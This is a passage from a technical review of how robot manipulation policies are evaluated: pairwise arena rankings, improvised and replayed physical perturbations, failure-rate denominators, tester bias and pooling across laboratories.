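*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that testers can have freedom and still produce comparable results. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same model of robot arm, mounted on a mobile table. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and hides their names from the evaluator. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs the two policies one after the other from starting conditions that match as closely as possible. Each rollout ends when the robot finishes or a time limit expires. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, picks the better policy and explains the choice in writing.

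Letting evaluators choose their own tests produces some that few planners would have listed. According to a language model's summary of the evaluation records, one policy moved when told to do absolutely nothing, but coped when an instruction misspelled "non-red" as "non-read". Atreya and colleagues add that this freedom lets evaluators set harder tasks as robots improve.

Free choice creates a problem for ranking, because one policy may have been tested on easier tasks than another. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, gives each policy an ability score θ. The probability that policy A beats policy B is σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A's score is one point higher, A should win about 73% of comparisons. The model assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions.

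Atreya and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of the tasks as well. In their model, each comparison belongs to one of several hidden types of task. On a task of type t, policy A succeeds with probability

q_A = σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t)

where τ_t is the difficulty of that type and ψ_A,t is any special strength or weakness A has on it. A wins outright when it succeeds and B fails, which has probability q_A(1 − q_B). Suppose A and B would succeed at an easy task with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90. A then wins outright in only 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, of comparisons. On a harder task where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, A wins outright in 36%. The model can use this difference to avoid reading a tie on an easy task as evidence that the policies are equally good.

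To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task after each of the 612 pairwise comparisons, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The average progress scores from all the rollouts gave a reference ranking, which the paper calls the "oracle". The ranking from pairwise comparisons agreed with the oracle better than a conventional evaluation did, with 44 rollouts per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

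This check favours RoboArena because the pairwise ranking and the oracle come from the same scenes, tasks and evaluators, and the oracle's 4,284 rollouts include the 1,224 used for the ranking. The conventional evaluation used different tasks, so it would have agreed less with the oracle even if it predicted performance in new settings equally well. The result does show that comparing two policies at a time on freely chosen tasks gives most of the information that testing all seven policies on those tasks would.

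Nguyen and colleagues provide a more independent check. Their evaluators made 5,699 comparisons among five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models that control the robot through an interface, using freely chosen tasks at 124 sites. Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the ranking uses these ratings as a starting estimate. Robots completed 30.7% of tasks rated 1 to 4 but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. The team then repeatedly split the sites into random halves and ranked the systems separately on each half. On two of the three robots, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. On the third, a low-cost arm, the figure was 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

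Free choice can produce rankings that different groups of sites agree on, but it does not guarantee them. Such agreement also doesn't show that a ranking holds for other kinds of test. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the five robot policies on 100 demonstrations of each predefined task, only 3 to 6 of the 10 pairs of policies, depending on the robot, kept their order. The extra training could explain some of these changes in order.

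The method also needs a steady supply of evaluators. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a data vendor's listing, reports 3,883 evaluation sessions as of 17 July 2026. A blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, warns that RoboArena's rankings can be much less certain because there are so few evaluators for so many policies.

RoboArena's results are not evidence for free-form perturbation, because its protocol has no step in which an evaluator pushes the arm or moves an object during a rollout. Evaluators vary the scene between comparisons and keep it the same within each one, as they do in RoboColosseum.

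The method would also be hard to extend to interference. An evaluator can put a mug back in the same spot for the second policy. But if she nudged the mug on impulse while the first policy was reaching for it, she would have to repeat that nudge at the same moment for the second policy, which would make the second rollout scripted. If she improvised again, the two policies would face different tests.

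### Physical robots under improvised interference

The best-known improvised perturbations are in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). While a robot hand turned the faces of a cube, researchers covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. In other tests they put a rubber glove on the hand or strapped several of its fingers together. They had not trained the policy for any of these perturbations, and report that it was "robust to all of them". The paper shows the perturbations in pictures and a video but gives neither a number of attempts nor a success rate for them. In *FINGR*, a paper on another cube-solving hand, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report about 99% success over 300 attempts to turn a layer, against 79.7% for a simpler policy. Readers can work out how uncertain those figures are, which they can't do for the 2019 perturbations.

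*Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced a way of generating robot movements that many later policies use. Its robot pushed a T-shaped block into position on a table, and succeeded 95% of the time in the main experiment. In a separate episode, a tester waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds, and the arm jittered but stayed on course. A tester also shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments, and the robot immediately began pushing from the opposite side. The 95% success rate does not cover either perturbation. The paper concludes that the method "may be able to" produce new behaviour in situations it has not seen. One episode can support that conclusion, but "robust to all of them" is a stronger claim because it implies that the robot would usually cope.

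More recent studies often report success rates as percentages. In *RL-100* (2025), a paper on robots that improve by practising on physical hardware, people pulled and dragged a towel while a robot folded it, and dragged, pushed and tapped a box during folding. They also twisted a nut against the robot for up to four seconds as it tried to unscrew it. The robot succeeded in 100% of the unscrewing and box-folding tests, and in 90% of the towel tests with a disturbance during grasping. The types of interference were named but people applied them by hand, so these tests are closer to the middle of the range between scripted and free-form.

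A score of 100% is stronger evidence when it comes from more rollouts. Ten successes in ten rollouts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. Fifty successes in fifty rollouts would raise that lower bound to 94%.

*HyperSim* (2026) used a looser rule, in which an operator abruptly changed the state of the target object while the policy was running. Policies whose training data included deliberately disrupted movements succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a policy without such data. These percentages are consistent with 20 rollouts per policy, in which case chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty. The comparison is also uncertain because the rule did not ensure that the changes were equally abrupt for each policy.

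Some papers still demonstrate robots' responses to perturbations without reporting a success rate. *VOFA* (2026) shows a box-pushing humanoid repositioning itself after an external perturbation, and describes this evidence as qualitative. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026) is more informative because it also describes failures, which engineers can act on even without a rate. When the cube moved out of place, the four-legged robot reached for it again. But once the robot had committed to pressing on the cube, a late perturbation could leave the flip incomplete or make the robot fall.

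### Does freedom find failures that a schedule misses?

The physical studies above don't settle whether improvised interference finds more kinds of failure than a fixed schedule, because they show recoveries or compare policies, not ways of testing. An experiment would answer this directly if it split one physical policy's testing time equally between a fixed schedule and people who may interfere as they like, then counted the kinds of failure found in each half.

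The closest measurement comes from a simulation study by Wang and colleagues. They trained six policies on a fixed set of block tasks, then tested them on those tasks and on variants made with their plain-English system. The policies stacked a yellow block on a red one, a training task, in 36% to 68% of attempts, but none exceeded 2% on a variant that required unstacking the blocks and stacking them again. Changes to the scene's appearance lowered success much less. A test limited to the original tasks would not have revealed the policies' inability to undo a step and redo it.

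That result supports widening the list of tests, which is not quite the same as improvising. The team created the variants by modifying the original tasks in set ways before the rollout began, and a variant, once written, is as fixed as any scripted test. Scheduled perturbations can also expose large weaknesses, as the moving bin did for Zhao and colleagues.

The evidence therefore favours using improvisation to discover failures and scripts to measure how common they are. In a case like the giant-cube study, a tester who has noticed that the robot falls when interference comes late could write a schedule with early and late perturbations and measure how often each causes a fall.

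### Uncounted attempts have no denominator

The main objection to free-form testing is that it usually doesn't produce a failure rate. Calculating one requires the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, and a tester who interferes with a robot until something interesting happens usually knows only the number of failures.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester spends an afternoon interfering with two policies, and reports six failures for policy A and three for policy B. B looks better. But the tester found A more fun to play with, and the full record would have looked like this:

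| Invented example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 6 | 3 |
| Attempts, which nobody wrote down | 60 | 15 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 20% |

B in fact failed twice as often. A video of successful recoveries has the same problem, because three recoveries could come from three attempts or from thirty.

Testers can still improvise if the laboratory fixes the number of rollouts before the session, say 30 for each policy. The tester must interfere in every rollout but may do so in any way, and every rollout counts. The laboratory needs these rules to calculate how often chance would produce a given gap between policies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A fails 4 times out of 30 (13%) and B fails 9 times (30%). A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in five, so the laboratory should not yet call A better. If the rates stayed the same over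 100 rollouts each, such a gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The budget can also be a fixed amount of time, but a budget of attempts is better for comparing policies. Suppose each policy gets one hour. Policy A completes 40 rollouts and fails 6 times, while the slower policy B completes 20 and fails 5 times. A fails more often per hour, but it fails in only 15% of its rollouts, compared with 25% for B. A budget of hours suits the comparison between improvisation and a schedule, where the tester's time is the resource that matters.

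For either kind of budget, the laboratory has to define an attempt, for example by allowing at most three perturbations per rollout, so that the tester cannot carry on until the robot fails. It also has to decide how to score the remaining trials when it cuts a session short. In their tests on predefined tasks, Nguyen and colleagues gave each policy 25 trials per task and scored any trials they cancelled for safety as zero. They stopped one policy after a single trial with a drawer and still scored it out of 25. This keeps the denominator at 25, but the resulting 0% is more a penalty for dangerous behaviour than a measurement of how often the policy fails.

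Even within a budget, the tester gets better at making a policy fail. After ten rollouts she may have noticed that the arm loses track of the cup whenever the cup slides behind the gripper, and she will exploit this in the next twenty. Later rollouts are then harder than earlier ones, so any margin of error is only approximate. Alternating between policies without telling her which is running spreads her improvement roughly equally over both. Each failure rate still depends on that particular tester's habits and her ideas about what is fair. If she finds a nudge that defeats policy A, she also can't be sure of reproducing it for policy B.

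## The case for recording a perturbation and replaying it

The third way to run a perturbation test is to record each perturbation so that the laboratory can deliver it again. If a tester had a good enough record of the nudge that made policy A fail, she could deliver the same nudge to policy B. The perturbations may still vary from one rollout to the next, by random draw or by a person's choice, so developers can't train for a known list. Delivering a recorded perturbation again, to the same policy or to another, is a *replay*. Two rollouts form a *paired trial* if they share the starting scene and the perturbation and differ only in the policy or method under test.

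### A recorded jolt on a physical arm

*Imagining Recovery*, from August 2026, describes such a protocol on a physical robot in unusual detail. The team tested a method that helps a policy recover without retraining it. When the system detects that a rollout has gone off course, it synthesises camera images to predict how the policy would have carried on from a recent good state. It then moves the arm, and any displaced objects that matter, to match that prediction, and hands control back to the policy. The team compared the same policy with and without this method.

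The robot was an xArm6, a six-jointed arm that picked up, placed and pushed a tennis ball, a red box and a gum bottle. Its policy learned from 100 demonstrations of each skill, all without interference. When nobody interfered, it succeeded in 19 of 20 rollouts for picking, 19 of 20 for placing and all 20 for pushing.

In one condition the arm received a sudden jolt, which worked as follows:

1. The team measured the shortest time in which the undisturbed policy completed the skill, and scheduled the jolt at 30%, 55% or 75% of that time.
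2. Software drew a displacement of 0.12 to 0.32 radians for each of the six joints, in a random direction, and scaled it down for the base joint and two wrist joints.
3. The software calculated where this would put the gripper. It accepted the draw only if the gripper would end up at least 10 cm above the table and 3 cm inside the edge of the workspace, with no joint near its limit. Otherwise it drew again, slightly smaller.
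4. The arm made the movement, and the software recorded it.
5. The team ran the other rollout of the pair straight afterwards, from the same layout and with the same instruction, and replayed the recorded jolt exactly.

In three of the other four conditions, the instruction changed during the rollout. The new instruction named a different object, asked for a different skill, or contradicted what the robot had already done. In the last condition, an operator rearranged the objects. Each condition had 20 rollouts on each side.

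| Condition | Policy alone | Policy with recovery method |
|---|---|---|
| New object to pick up | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| New skill (pushing instead of picking up) | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Instruction that conflicts with the scene | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Jolt to the arm | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Objects rearranged by an operator | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All conditions | 21 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The controller also logged why each rollout stopped, and the operator confirmed the reason at the end. A collision or an emergency stop ended 21 of the 100 rollouts without the recovery method and 5 with it. In one of those 5, the jolt knocked the arm into clutter. The acceptance rule covers the table, the workspace and the joints, but not the other objects on the table.

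Pairing could be most informative in the jolt condition, which shows the smallest gap. If the two sets of 20 rollouts are treated as separate groups, a gap as large as 9 versus 17 successes would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A paired analysis uses only the pairs in which one rollout succeeded and the other failed. The totals are consistent with eight such pairs, all favouring the recovery method, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. They are also consistent with fourteen such pairs, split eleven to three in its favour, which would happen about 6% of the time. The tables in *Imagining Recovery* give only totals, so they don't show the actual split. Laboratories that pair their trials should publish the result of each pair.

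This comparison was also an easy case for replay. Both rollouts in a pair used the same policy, and the recovery method does not move the arm until it detects a problem, so the arm was probably in nearly the same place at the jolt in both. Two different policies might have their arms 20 cm apart at that moment. The same joint movement would then take the arms to different places, one of which might fail the safety check. A laboratory comparing different policies therefore needs to repeat the safety check before each replay. If the check fails, the laboratory should drop the whole pair, because if it dropped only one rollout, the policies would face different sets of jolts.

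### The same protocol with a person's hands

The rearrangement condition involved a person, and the team handled it differently. At the scheduled moment, the controller froze the arm and prompted the operator, who moved all three objects and then released the arm. The system observed the scene again and the policy resumed. Moving every object made the test harder for the recovery method, because it had to determine which moves mattered.

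Freezing the arm while an operator moves the objects removes the operator's timing from the result. The arm stays in the same position whether the operator takes four seconds or ten. However, the policy never has to deal with a moving object, because the objects are already in their new places when it restarts. In a kitchen, people will reach past a robot while it is moving.

The rearrangement was also not a true replay. The team kept the same objects and coarse layout within a pair, but a ball could still end up a few centimetres from where it had been in the other rollout. Differences of that size are unlikely to explain a result of 4 successes against 19, but they could easily determine the outcome if the counts were 14 and 17.

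### What a commanded jolt leaves out

The main weakness of the jolt is that it came from the robot's own motors. When a person shoves a robot arm, the hand applies a force at one point for as long as it stays there, and how far the arm moves depends on how stiffly the motors hold their position. A commanded jolt moves a stiff arm and a yielding arm by the same amount, so it can't show that a controller gives way too easily. It also produces no hand contact for touch or force sensors to register, and no hand appears in the camera image.

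Other researchers also perturb robots through their commands. *GAINS* (2026) describes rules that add random noise to the robot's actions for a fixed number of steps. In a rope-straightening task, the rule doubles the commanded movement and, in half the episodes, turns lifting into lowering. Perturbations like these are easy to store and repeat because each is a short list of numbers.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) overrides the robot's controls to cause errors in simulation, but not on the physical robot. In the simulated benchmark, the gripper closes too early, opens for 30 steps during the lift, or closes in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. Each trial on the physical two-armed robot instead has one physical perturbation, such as moving the object or forcing it to slip, at a stage of the task chosen in advance. The researchers also created errors by hand when they collected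 examples of recovery on the physical robot, because friction, contact, fluids and soft materials are hard to script.

A commanded jolt can be a reasonable substitute for a shove when the policy receives only camera images and joint positions, as many policies do, including the one on the xArm6. If the jolt and the shove leave the arm in the same pose, the policy receives almost the same input after either one, and the test measures how it recovers from that pose. This argument is convincing when the gripper is empty and the person has moved their hand away. It is weaker when the gripper is holding something, because a shove can make the object slip, and it fails if the person is still holding the arm or the policy uses a force sensor.

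A laboratory could check whether commanded jolts can replace shoves by hand on its own robot. A tester would shove the arm 30 times while the joint sensors recorded how far each joint moved. The laboratory would then command the same 30 movements from the same starting scenes and compare the success rates. If the rates were close, it could use commanded jolts for that robot and policy, and it would have a set of jolts as large as a person's shoves.

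### What a record needs to contain

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tests policies on a group of low-cost robot arms. The team released the trained policies and the environment they run in, so the software is easy to rerun. But the operators varied the object positions without recording them, so nobody can check whether one policy got harder positions than another, or return an object to where it was when a policy failed. The operators also decided for themselves when to stop a rollout, which the team says could have affected the failure rates.

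A useful record also separates the intended perturbation from the one that happened. *ProWorld* (2026) does this in simulation. Its software replays successful grasps with the arm's path shifted so that the gripper misses. For each shifted run, a file lists the original run, the requested shift, the actual shift when the gripper closed, and whether the object rose. The difference between the two shifts matters more when a person delivers the perturbation by hand.

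The following invented record describes a tester sliding a cup sideways as the gripper approaches it. The 12 cm distance and the 6 cm trigger come from the simulated tests in *Imagining Recovery*, where the target normally moves at a scheduled time but moves immediately if the gripper comes within 6 cm sooner.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting scene | One image from each camera; cup 42.0 cm in front of the robot's base and 10.5 cm to the right, handle pointing away; blinds closed |
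| Policy | Name and version of the trained network; 8 movements per image; random seed 7 |
| Trigger | Fingertips within 6 cm of the cup |
| Onset | 4.35 s into the rollout, 0.25 s after the trigger; fingertips 4.5 cm from the cup |
| Contact | Tester's index finger on the right side of the cup, 3 cm above the table |
| Requested path | 12 cm to the left in a straight line |
| Achieved path | 11.6 cm to the left and 0.8 cm towards the robot; cup turned by 9° |
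| Duration and speed | 0.70 s; peak speed 31 cm/s |
| Permitted range | 10 to 14 cm in any direction; one slide per rollout; cup stays upright, within 75 cm of the base and clear of other objects |
| Measurement | Marker on the cup; overhead camera at 60 images per second; error about 3 mm |
| Stopping reason | Cup on its side after 10.4 s |
| Outcome | Failure: gripper closed on air at 5.3 s, reopened, and tipped the cup over on the second attempt |

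Several of these fields are easy to leave out. Recording the random seed removes one source of variation, since many policies generate their movements partly at random and can respond differently to the same image. Readers need the permitted range to tell whether the tester chose an ordinary slide or the most severe one the rules allowed. The stopping reason is separate from the outcome because a rollout that ends when the tester loses patience is a different kind of failure from one that ends with the cup tipped over.

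The record needs the actual onset as well as the trigger. The rule was to move the cup when the fingertips were 6 cm away, but the tester took a quarter of a second to react, and by then the gripper was 1.5 cm closer. Replaying the rule as written would give the policy more warning than it had in the original failure. For a blow from a ram or a pendulum, the record would give the momentum instead of the path and duration.

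### Measuring what a person did

Measuring how far an object moved is fairly easy. In *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018), a tester moved the object by hand once during each grasp attempt, and a grid on the table showed that it had moved at least 10 cm and turned at least 25°. The paper reports 66 successes in 80 attempts on one set of objects and 106 in 120 on another. The grid only established a minimum, though, so a reader can't tell whether the typical movement was 11 cm or 20 cm.

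A camera and a printed marker can measure each movement. *The Grasp Reset Mechanism* (2024) describes a machine that returns an object to its starting place between grasps. Over 20 resets, the object's position varied by an average of 0.05 mm and its angle by 2.0°, as measured by an overhead camera tracking a marker on the object. Those figures include the camera's random error, so that error must also have been small, but they would not reveal a constant offset. Converting the object's position into the robot's coordinates adds another error. On the xArm6, a check of the fixed camera's calibration showed an error of 4.3 mm.

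A few millimetres matter little in a 12 cm slide, but timing is harder to get right. The cameras on the xArm6 take 30 images per second, and a cup moving at 31 cm/s travels about 1 cm between images, so they would locate the cup at onset less precisely than the marker measurement suggests. A faster camera is an inexpensive solution.

If the tester's hand is part of the perturbation, the laboratory may want to record the hand as well. In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (2026), six people wore a motion-capture glove that tracked 22 points on the hand 100 times per second.

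*ARBot* (Chhajed, 2026) captured people's movements and replayed them with a robot arm to test augmented-reality software, which overlays graphics on a camera's view, rather than robot policies. People either moved a phone that tracked its own position or wore a motion sensor on the wrist in front of a depth camera. With both methods, the median distance between the path the system commanded and the path the arm followed was about 5 mm, which does not include errors in capturing the hand's movement. The worst 5% of errors exceeded 39.7 mm with the phone and 26.8 mm with the camera and wrist sensor. Chhajed attributes the phone's large errors to probable tracking failures during fast movement. Someone interfering with a robot moves fast, so the method is likely to be least accurate for the movements that matter most in testing robot policies.

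Forces are harder to measure. The simplest way to measure a push on the robot is with a sensor the tester holds. *Momentum Control with Hierarchical Inverse Dynamics on a Torque-Controlled Humanoid* (2014) describes a push stick with a force sensor that recorded the force throughout each push. The stick was connected to the same computer as the robot's sensors, so the researchers could line up the push with the robot's response. A tester with such a stick can push wherever and whenever she likes and still have a full record of the force.

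Putting the sensor on the body being pushed is more restrictive. In *Study of Humanoid Push Recovery Based on Experiments* (2014), researchers pushed people with a tool like a wooden hammer and measured the force with a pad on the person's back. The pad covered 14.5 cm², so they could only push from one direction. It measured forces from 1 to 100 newtons, whereas the pendulum blows that toppled the wheeled humanoid Alter-Ego were above 500 newtons.

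When the tester and the robot push an object at the same time, the robot's force sensor can't replace the stick. *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction* (2025) explains that the sensor measures the person's push and the friction under the object together, and can't separate them. The researchers considered it impractical to attach a sensor to every object and tracked the person's posture instead. When a tester moves an object, it therefore makes sense to record the object's path and leave out the force.

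### Delivering it again

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found that a replay in simulation can be exact if the program rebuilds the scene from the start and reapplies the recorded motor commands. *RoboRecover* (2026) checks its replayed starting states against the originals. On a physical robot, the method used to deliver the perturbation limits how closely a replay can match the original.

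The cheapest way to replay a recorded perturbation is to have a person follow the record. Laboratories already reproduce starting scenes this way. In the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), operators overlaid the live camera image on a stored picture of the scene and adjusted the objects until the two matched. Software corrected for differences in camera position so that several robot stations could share the same scenes. Operators still misplaced objects, used similar but incorrect ones, or forgot some. To replay the moving of a cup, the overlay could show where the cup must end up, and a sound could signal when to start moving it.

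An overlay helps with where the cup stops but much less with how it gets there. Chhajed measured how well people repeat a whole movement by having eleven people each trace a rectangle three times. The robot arm then replayed each person's first attempt five times. The figures give the typical spread between attempts at matching moments.

| Capture method | Spread between a person's attempts | Spread between the arm's replays |
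|---|---|---|
| Phone | 75.59 mm | 7.40 mm |
| Camera and wrist sensor | 46.48 mm | 13.73 mm |

The arm was about ten times as consistent as the people using the phone, and about three times as consistent as those using the other method. These figures probably overstate how inconsistent people would be when moving a cup on a table. The participants were moving freely in the air, and because the comparison is between matching moments, differences in pace count as differences in position. A person sliding a cup to a mark has the table and the mark as guides. But a tester trying to repeat a 0.70-second slide also has to match its pace, and an overlay doesn't help with that.

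A second robot arm could push the cup along the recorded path. Chhajed's arm traced shapes without pushing anything in tests, so contact with a cup might add errors. Its safety software also limits sudden changes of speed. When people traced a square, the largest errors were at the corners, where the arm rounded off the turn. An arm with this software would also soften a jerk or a snatch. An arm can also put the cup back on its mark before each replay. In *Reactive Correction of Object Placement Errors for Robotic Arrangement Tasks* (2023), a physical arm's average placement error fell from 3.72 mm to 0.72 mm after it nudged the objects into place.

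Machines that only move the object are simpler. *Spatial Attention* (2026) describes a test in which a camera slider, a motorised rail for filming, moved a cube sideways while a robot tried to grasp it. The researchers varied the direction by setting the slider at five angles. In *DGBench*, Burgess-Limerick, Lehnert and colleagues (2022) built a platform that two motors drive in any direction across an area of 28 by 28 cm, and published the design so that others could build it. They stored 20 winding paths, each made of 5 cm stretches with a random turn between them, and tested three camera arrangements on all of them at speeds from 10 to 20 cm/s.

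One reason for building the motorised platform was that in earlier tests, a person moved the object as the robot approached but stopped before the robot's fingers closed. Many robots lose sight of the object in that last phase, and a wrist-mounted depth camera cannot measure anything so close, so the earlier tests left out the moment when the robots were weakest. The platform keeps moving until the object leaves it, and its speed does not depend on what the robot is doing.

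The platform's top speed is 25 cm/s, so it could not reproduce the invented slide above, which peaks at 31 cm/s. Slowing the slide to a peak of 25 cm/s would lengthen it from 0.70 to about 0.87 seconds and give the policy more time to react. The cup would also stand on equipment that the policy may never have seen in training, so the laboratory should first run the policy with the cup on the stationary platform.

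The linear impactor can repeatedly push a robot's body with a chosen momentum, to within a small error. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes a cheaper device, made from off-the-shelf materials, that applies a set weight to a standing humanoid for a set time. Neither machine can replay a recorded shove that grows, eases off and grows again. A motorised pendulum like the one Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues proposed comes closer, because it is meant to apply a force that varies over time. Perturbations can also come from the ground. *COMTEST Project* (2021) describes a moving surface for testing a humanoid's balance. In the 2014 humanoid study, the researchers also put a motion sensor on the rolling or tilting platform under the robot. A machine like COMTEST's could in principle reproduce that kind of recorded motion.

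### Nudges chosen to defeat one policy

Even an accurately replayed perturbation can make a comparison unfair, for example if the laboratory chose it because one policy failed on it. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and each fails one nudge in five at random. A tester nudges A 50 times, gets 10 failures, and replays those 10 nudges on B, which fails about 2. B looks more robust, but A would also fail only about 2 if the tester replayed the same 10 nudges on it.

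Replaying all 50 nudges on both policies fixes this, but another problem remains because the tester was watching A when she chose them. Many of the nudges may exploit a weakness she noticed in A, and B may have a different one that she never looked for. The laboratory can balance this by having her improvise 25 nudges against each policy and replaying each set on the other. It could also record the nudges against a third policy that is not part of the comparison. The jolts on the xArm6 did not have this problem because the software drew them at random. Random draws ignore each policy's weaknesses, which makes them fairer but also less likely to find a particular policy's weak point.

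## Whether results agree between testers and between laboratories

A tester who moves a cup by hand decides where it starts, when it moves and how far it goes. A second tester with the same written instructions will decide a little differently. If these differences change the score by less than the gap between the policies being compared, it hardly matters who runs the test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that it can matter a great deal. The paper describes a service that lets developers run policies over the internet on ten physical robots. It reports from experience that the success rate of one policy on one task, with the same objects, can swing between 0% and 100% when someone repeats the test.

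### How the tester changes the score

Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester run the same test on two tasks, each with a policy trained for it. The testers picked the objects from a pool, put them in their starting places and watched the robot.

- Experienced testers had collected the demonstrations that the policy learned from. Their instructions were to copy the spread of starting positions in those demonstrations as closely as they could.
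- "Ignorant" testers began as soon as they had read the task description, and had only that and common sense to go on.
- "Adaptive" testers had developed the policies themselves and wanted them to score well.

The adaptive testers recorded higher success rates than the others, and the ignorant testers' rates were less stable. The experienced testers came closer to a fair measurement, although Yakefu and colleagues note that people find it inherently difficult to reproduce a precise spread of positions. They describe the variation between testers as considerable even with enough runs. Two tasks are enough to show that the tester can affect the result, but too few to give a good estimate of how large the effect is on a typical task.

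The adaptive testers got higher scores because of what Yakefu and colleagues call the "sweet spot effect". The researchers plotted every position in which one of these testers had placed a box and marked whether the robot succeeded. The tester had found a location and angle at which the policy usually worked and used them often, though the placements looked random. A developer may do this without intending to cheat, for example by placing a box nearer the middle of the table after watching the arm miss one near the edge. Ignorant testers can land on a sweet spot by accident, or on a spot that the policy handles badly. They also don't know how far the positions are supposed to vary, so their scores are inconsistent.

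This experiment tested starting positions, and nobody moved anything during a rollout. A tester who introduces a perturbation mid-rollout also chooses its distance, direction and moment, and a policy can perform better with some of these choices than with others. It is therefore reasonable to expect at least as much variation between testers in a perturbation test, but this is an inference from the results on starting positions.

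Consistent differences between testers affect agreement more than random ones. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time when the cup slides 9 cm, 70% at 10 cm and 60% at 11 cm. If two testers aim for 10 cm and their slides vary by up to a centimetre either way, both will record about 70%, because the short slides offset the long ones. But if one tester habitually stops at 9 cm and the other at 11 cm, they will record about 80% and 60%, and extra rollouts will not remove the difference. Chhajed's measurements of people tracing shapes in the air compare each person with themselves, so they show random variation. Measuring consistent differences would require giving several people the same script and comparing their average slides.

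The service now uses an image overlay, like the Toyota Research Institute's, to fix the starting scene. The tester moves the objects until they match a stored picture, taken from demonstrations that Yakefu and colleagues set aside before training, and also checks things like the position of the table. A newcomer can do this without knowing the training data, and Yakefu and colleagues found newcomers' scores steadier than those of the experienced testers.

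Every policy faces the same reference scenes, so a developer could tune a policy to them. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they have not seen it happen. The overlay also doesn't control the light or the slow drift of the cameras. They argue that a good policy should cope with both. To support this, they altered the images from one moment of a typical run and found that the policies' planned movements hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because it covers a single moment and shows only what the policies would do next, not whether they would finish the task. Arkhangelskiy's result with the camera and the bin suggests the opposite.

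### Stable scores and fair rankings

Yakefu and colleagues distinguish two qualities a laboratory can want from a repeated test. *Stability* is how little one policy's score varies when testers evaluate it on the same task several times. *Fairness* is how consistently a set of policies keeps the same ranking. (The Digit study used "fair" differently, for equipment that delivers the same push whatever the robot does.) Perfectly stable scores would also give a fair ranking, because the order cannot change if the scores don't. But a ranking can be fair even when the scores are unstable. If the room is darker on Tuesday, two policies may both score 20 points lower than on Monday and still finish in the same order.

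The image overlay is meant to make results more stable. To improve fairness in competitions, Yakefu and colleagues propose a protocol in which the tester prepares the scene, software runs a randomly chosen policy, and the tester watches without knowing which one it is. The service itself offers only the protocol for scoring one policy at a time.

They say that under the hidden protocol, a tester cannot change the order of two policies if one is really better. This is convincing for a tester who wants policy A to win, because he can't save the easy scenes for A. It is less convincing when the policies work best from different starting positions. If A works best with the box on the left and B with the box on the right, a tester who tends to put things on the left will help A without knowing it. The ranking then depends on the tester's habits, even though he doesn't know which policy is running.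 Drawing the starting positions at random from a written range would solve this.

Improvised perturbations can also unblind the tester. The tester prepares the scene before the software randomly picks a policy, but nudges the cup after watching the arm for several seconds. Policies often move differently, with one hesitating and another swooping, so an experienced tester may well recognise which one is running. To keep the test blind, the tester would have to write down the distance, direction and trigger of the nudge before the draw. The tester could still invent a new nudge for every scene, but each would be scripted by the time the rollout began.

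### How pooling results can reverse a ranking

Stability matters more when someone combines results from several laboratories than when everyone compares policies within a single one. For example, two laboratories might nudge a cup while a robot reaches for it, one gently and the other hard.

| Invented example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 (gentle) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
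| Laboratory 2 (hard) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Pooled | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Both laboratories find that A is better by 10 percentage points, but the pooled result puts B ahead by 20. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because most of B's rollouts took place in the gentle laboratory and most of A's in the hard one. The pooled rates in the bottom row therefore mainly reflect where each policy was tested, and a reader who relied on them alone would choose the wrong policy.

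The laboratories could avoid this by running each policy equally often, or by calculating the difference within each laboratory and then averaging. In the example, averaging the two laboratories' rates with equal weight gives 65% for A and 55% for B. RoboArena avoids the problem by having an evaluator compare two policies on the same scene at one site. *ArmnetBench v0.1* explains this choice by saying that absolute success rates are not comparable across sites.

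These remedies assume that the laboratories rank the policies in the same order. If policy A recovers better from small nudges and policy B from large ones, a laboratory that uses small nudges will correctly rank A first, and one that uses large nudges will correctly rank B first. Averaging their results would hide this difference between the policies, so the laboratories should report both results with the size of their nudges.

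### When one test is harder than another

Calling one laboratory "gentle" and another "hard" assumes that their tests can be compared. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, show that the usual measures of difficulty do not guarantee that a robot that passes the harder test will also pass the easier one. All their tests use simulated robots and vehicles.

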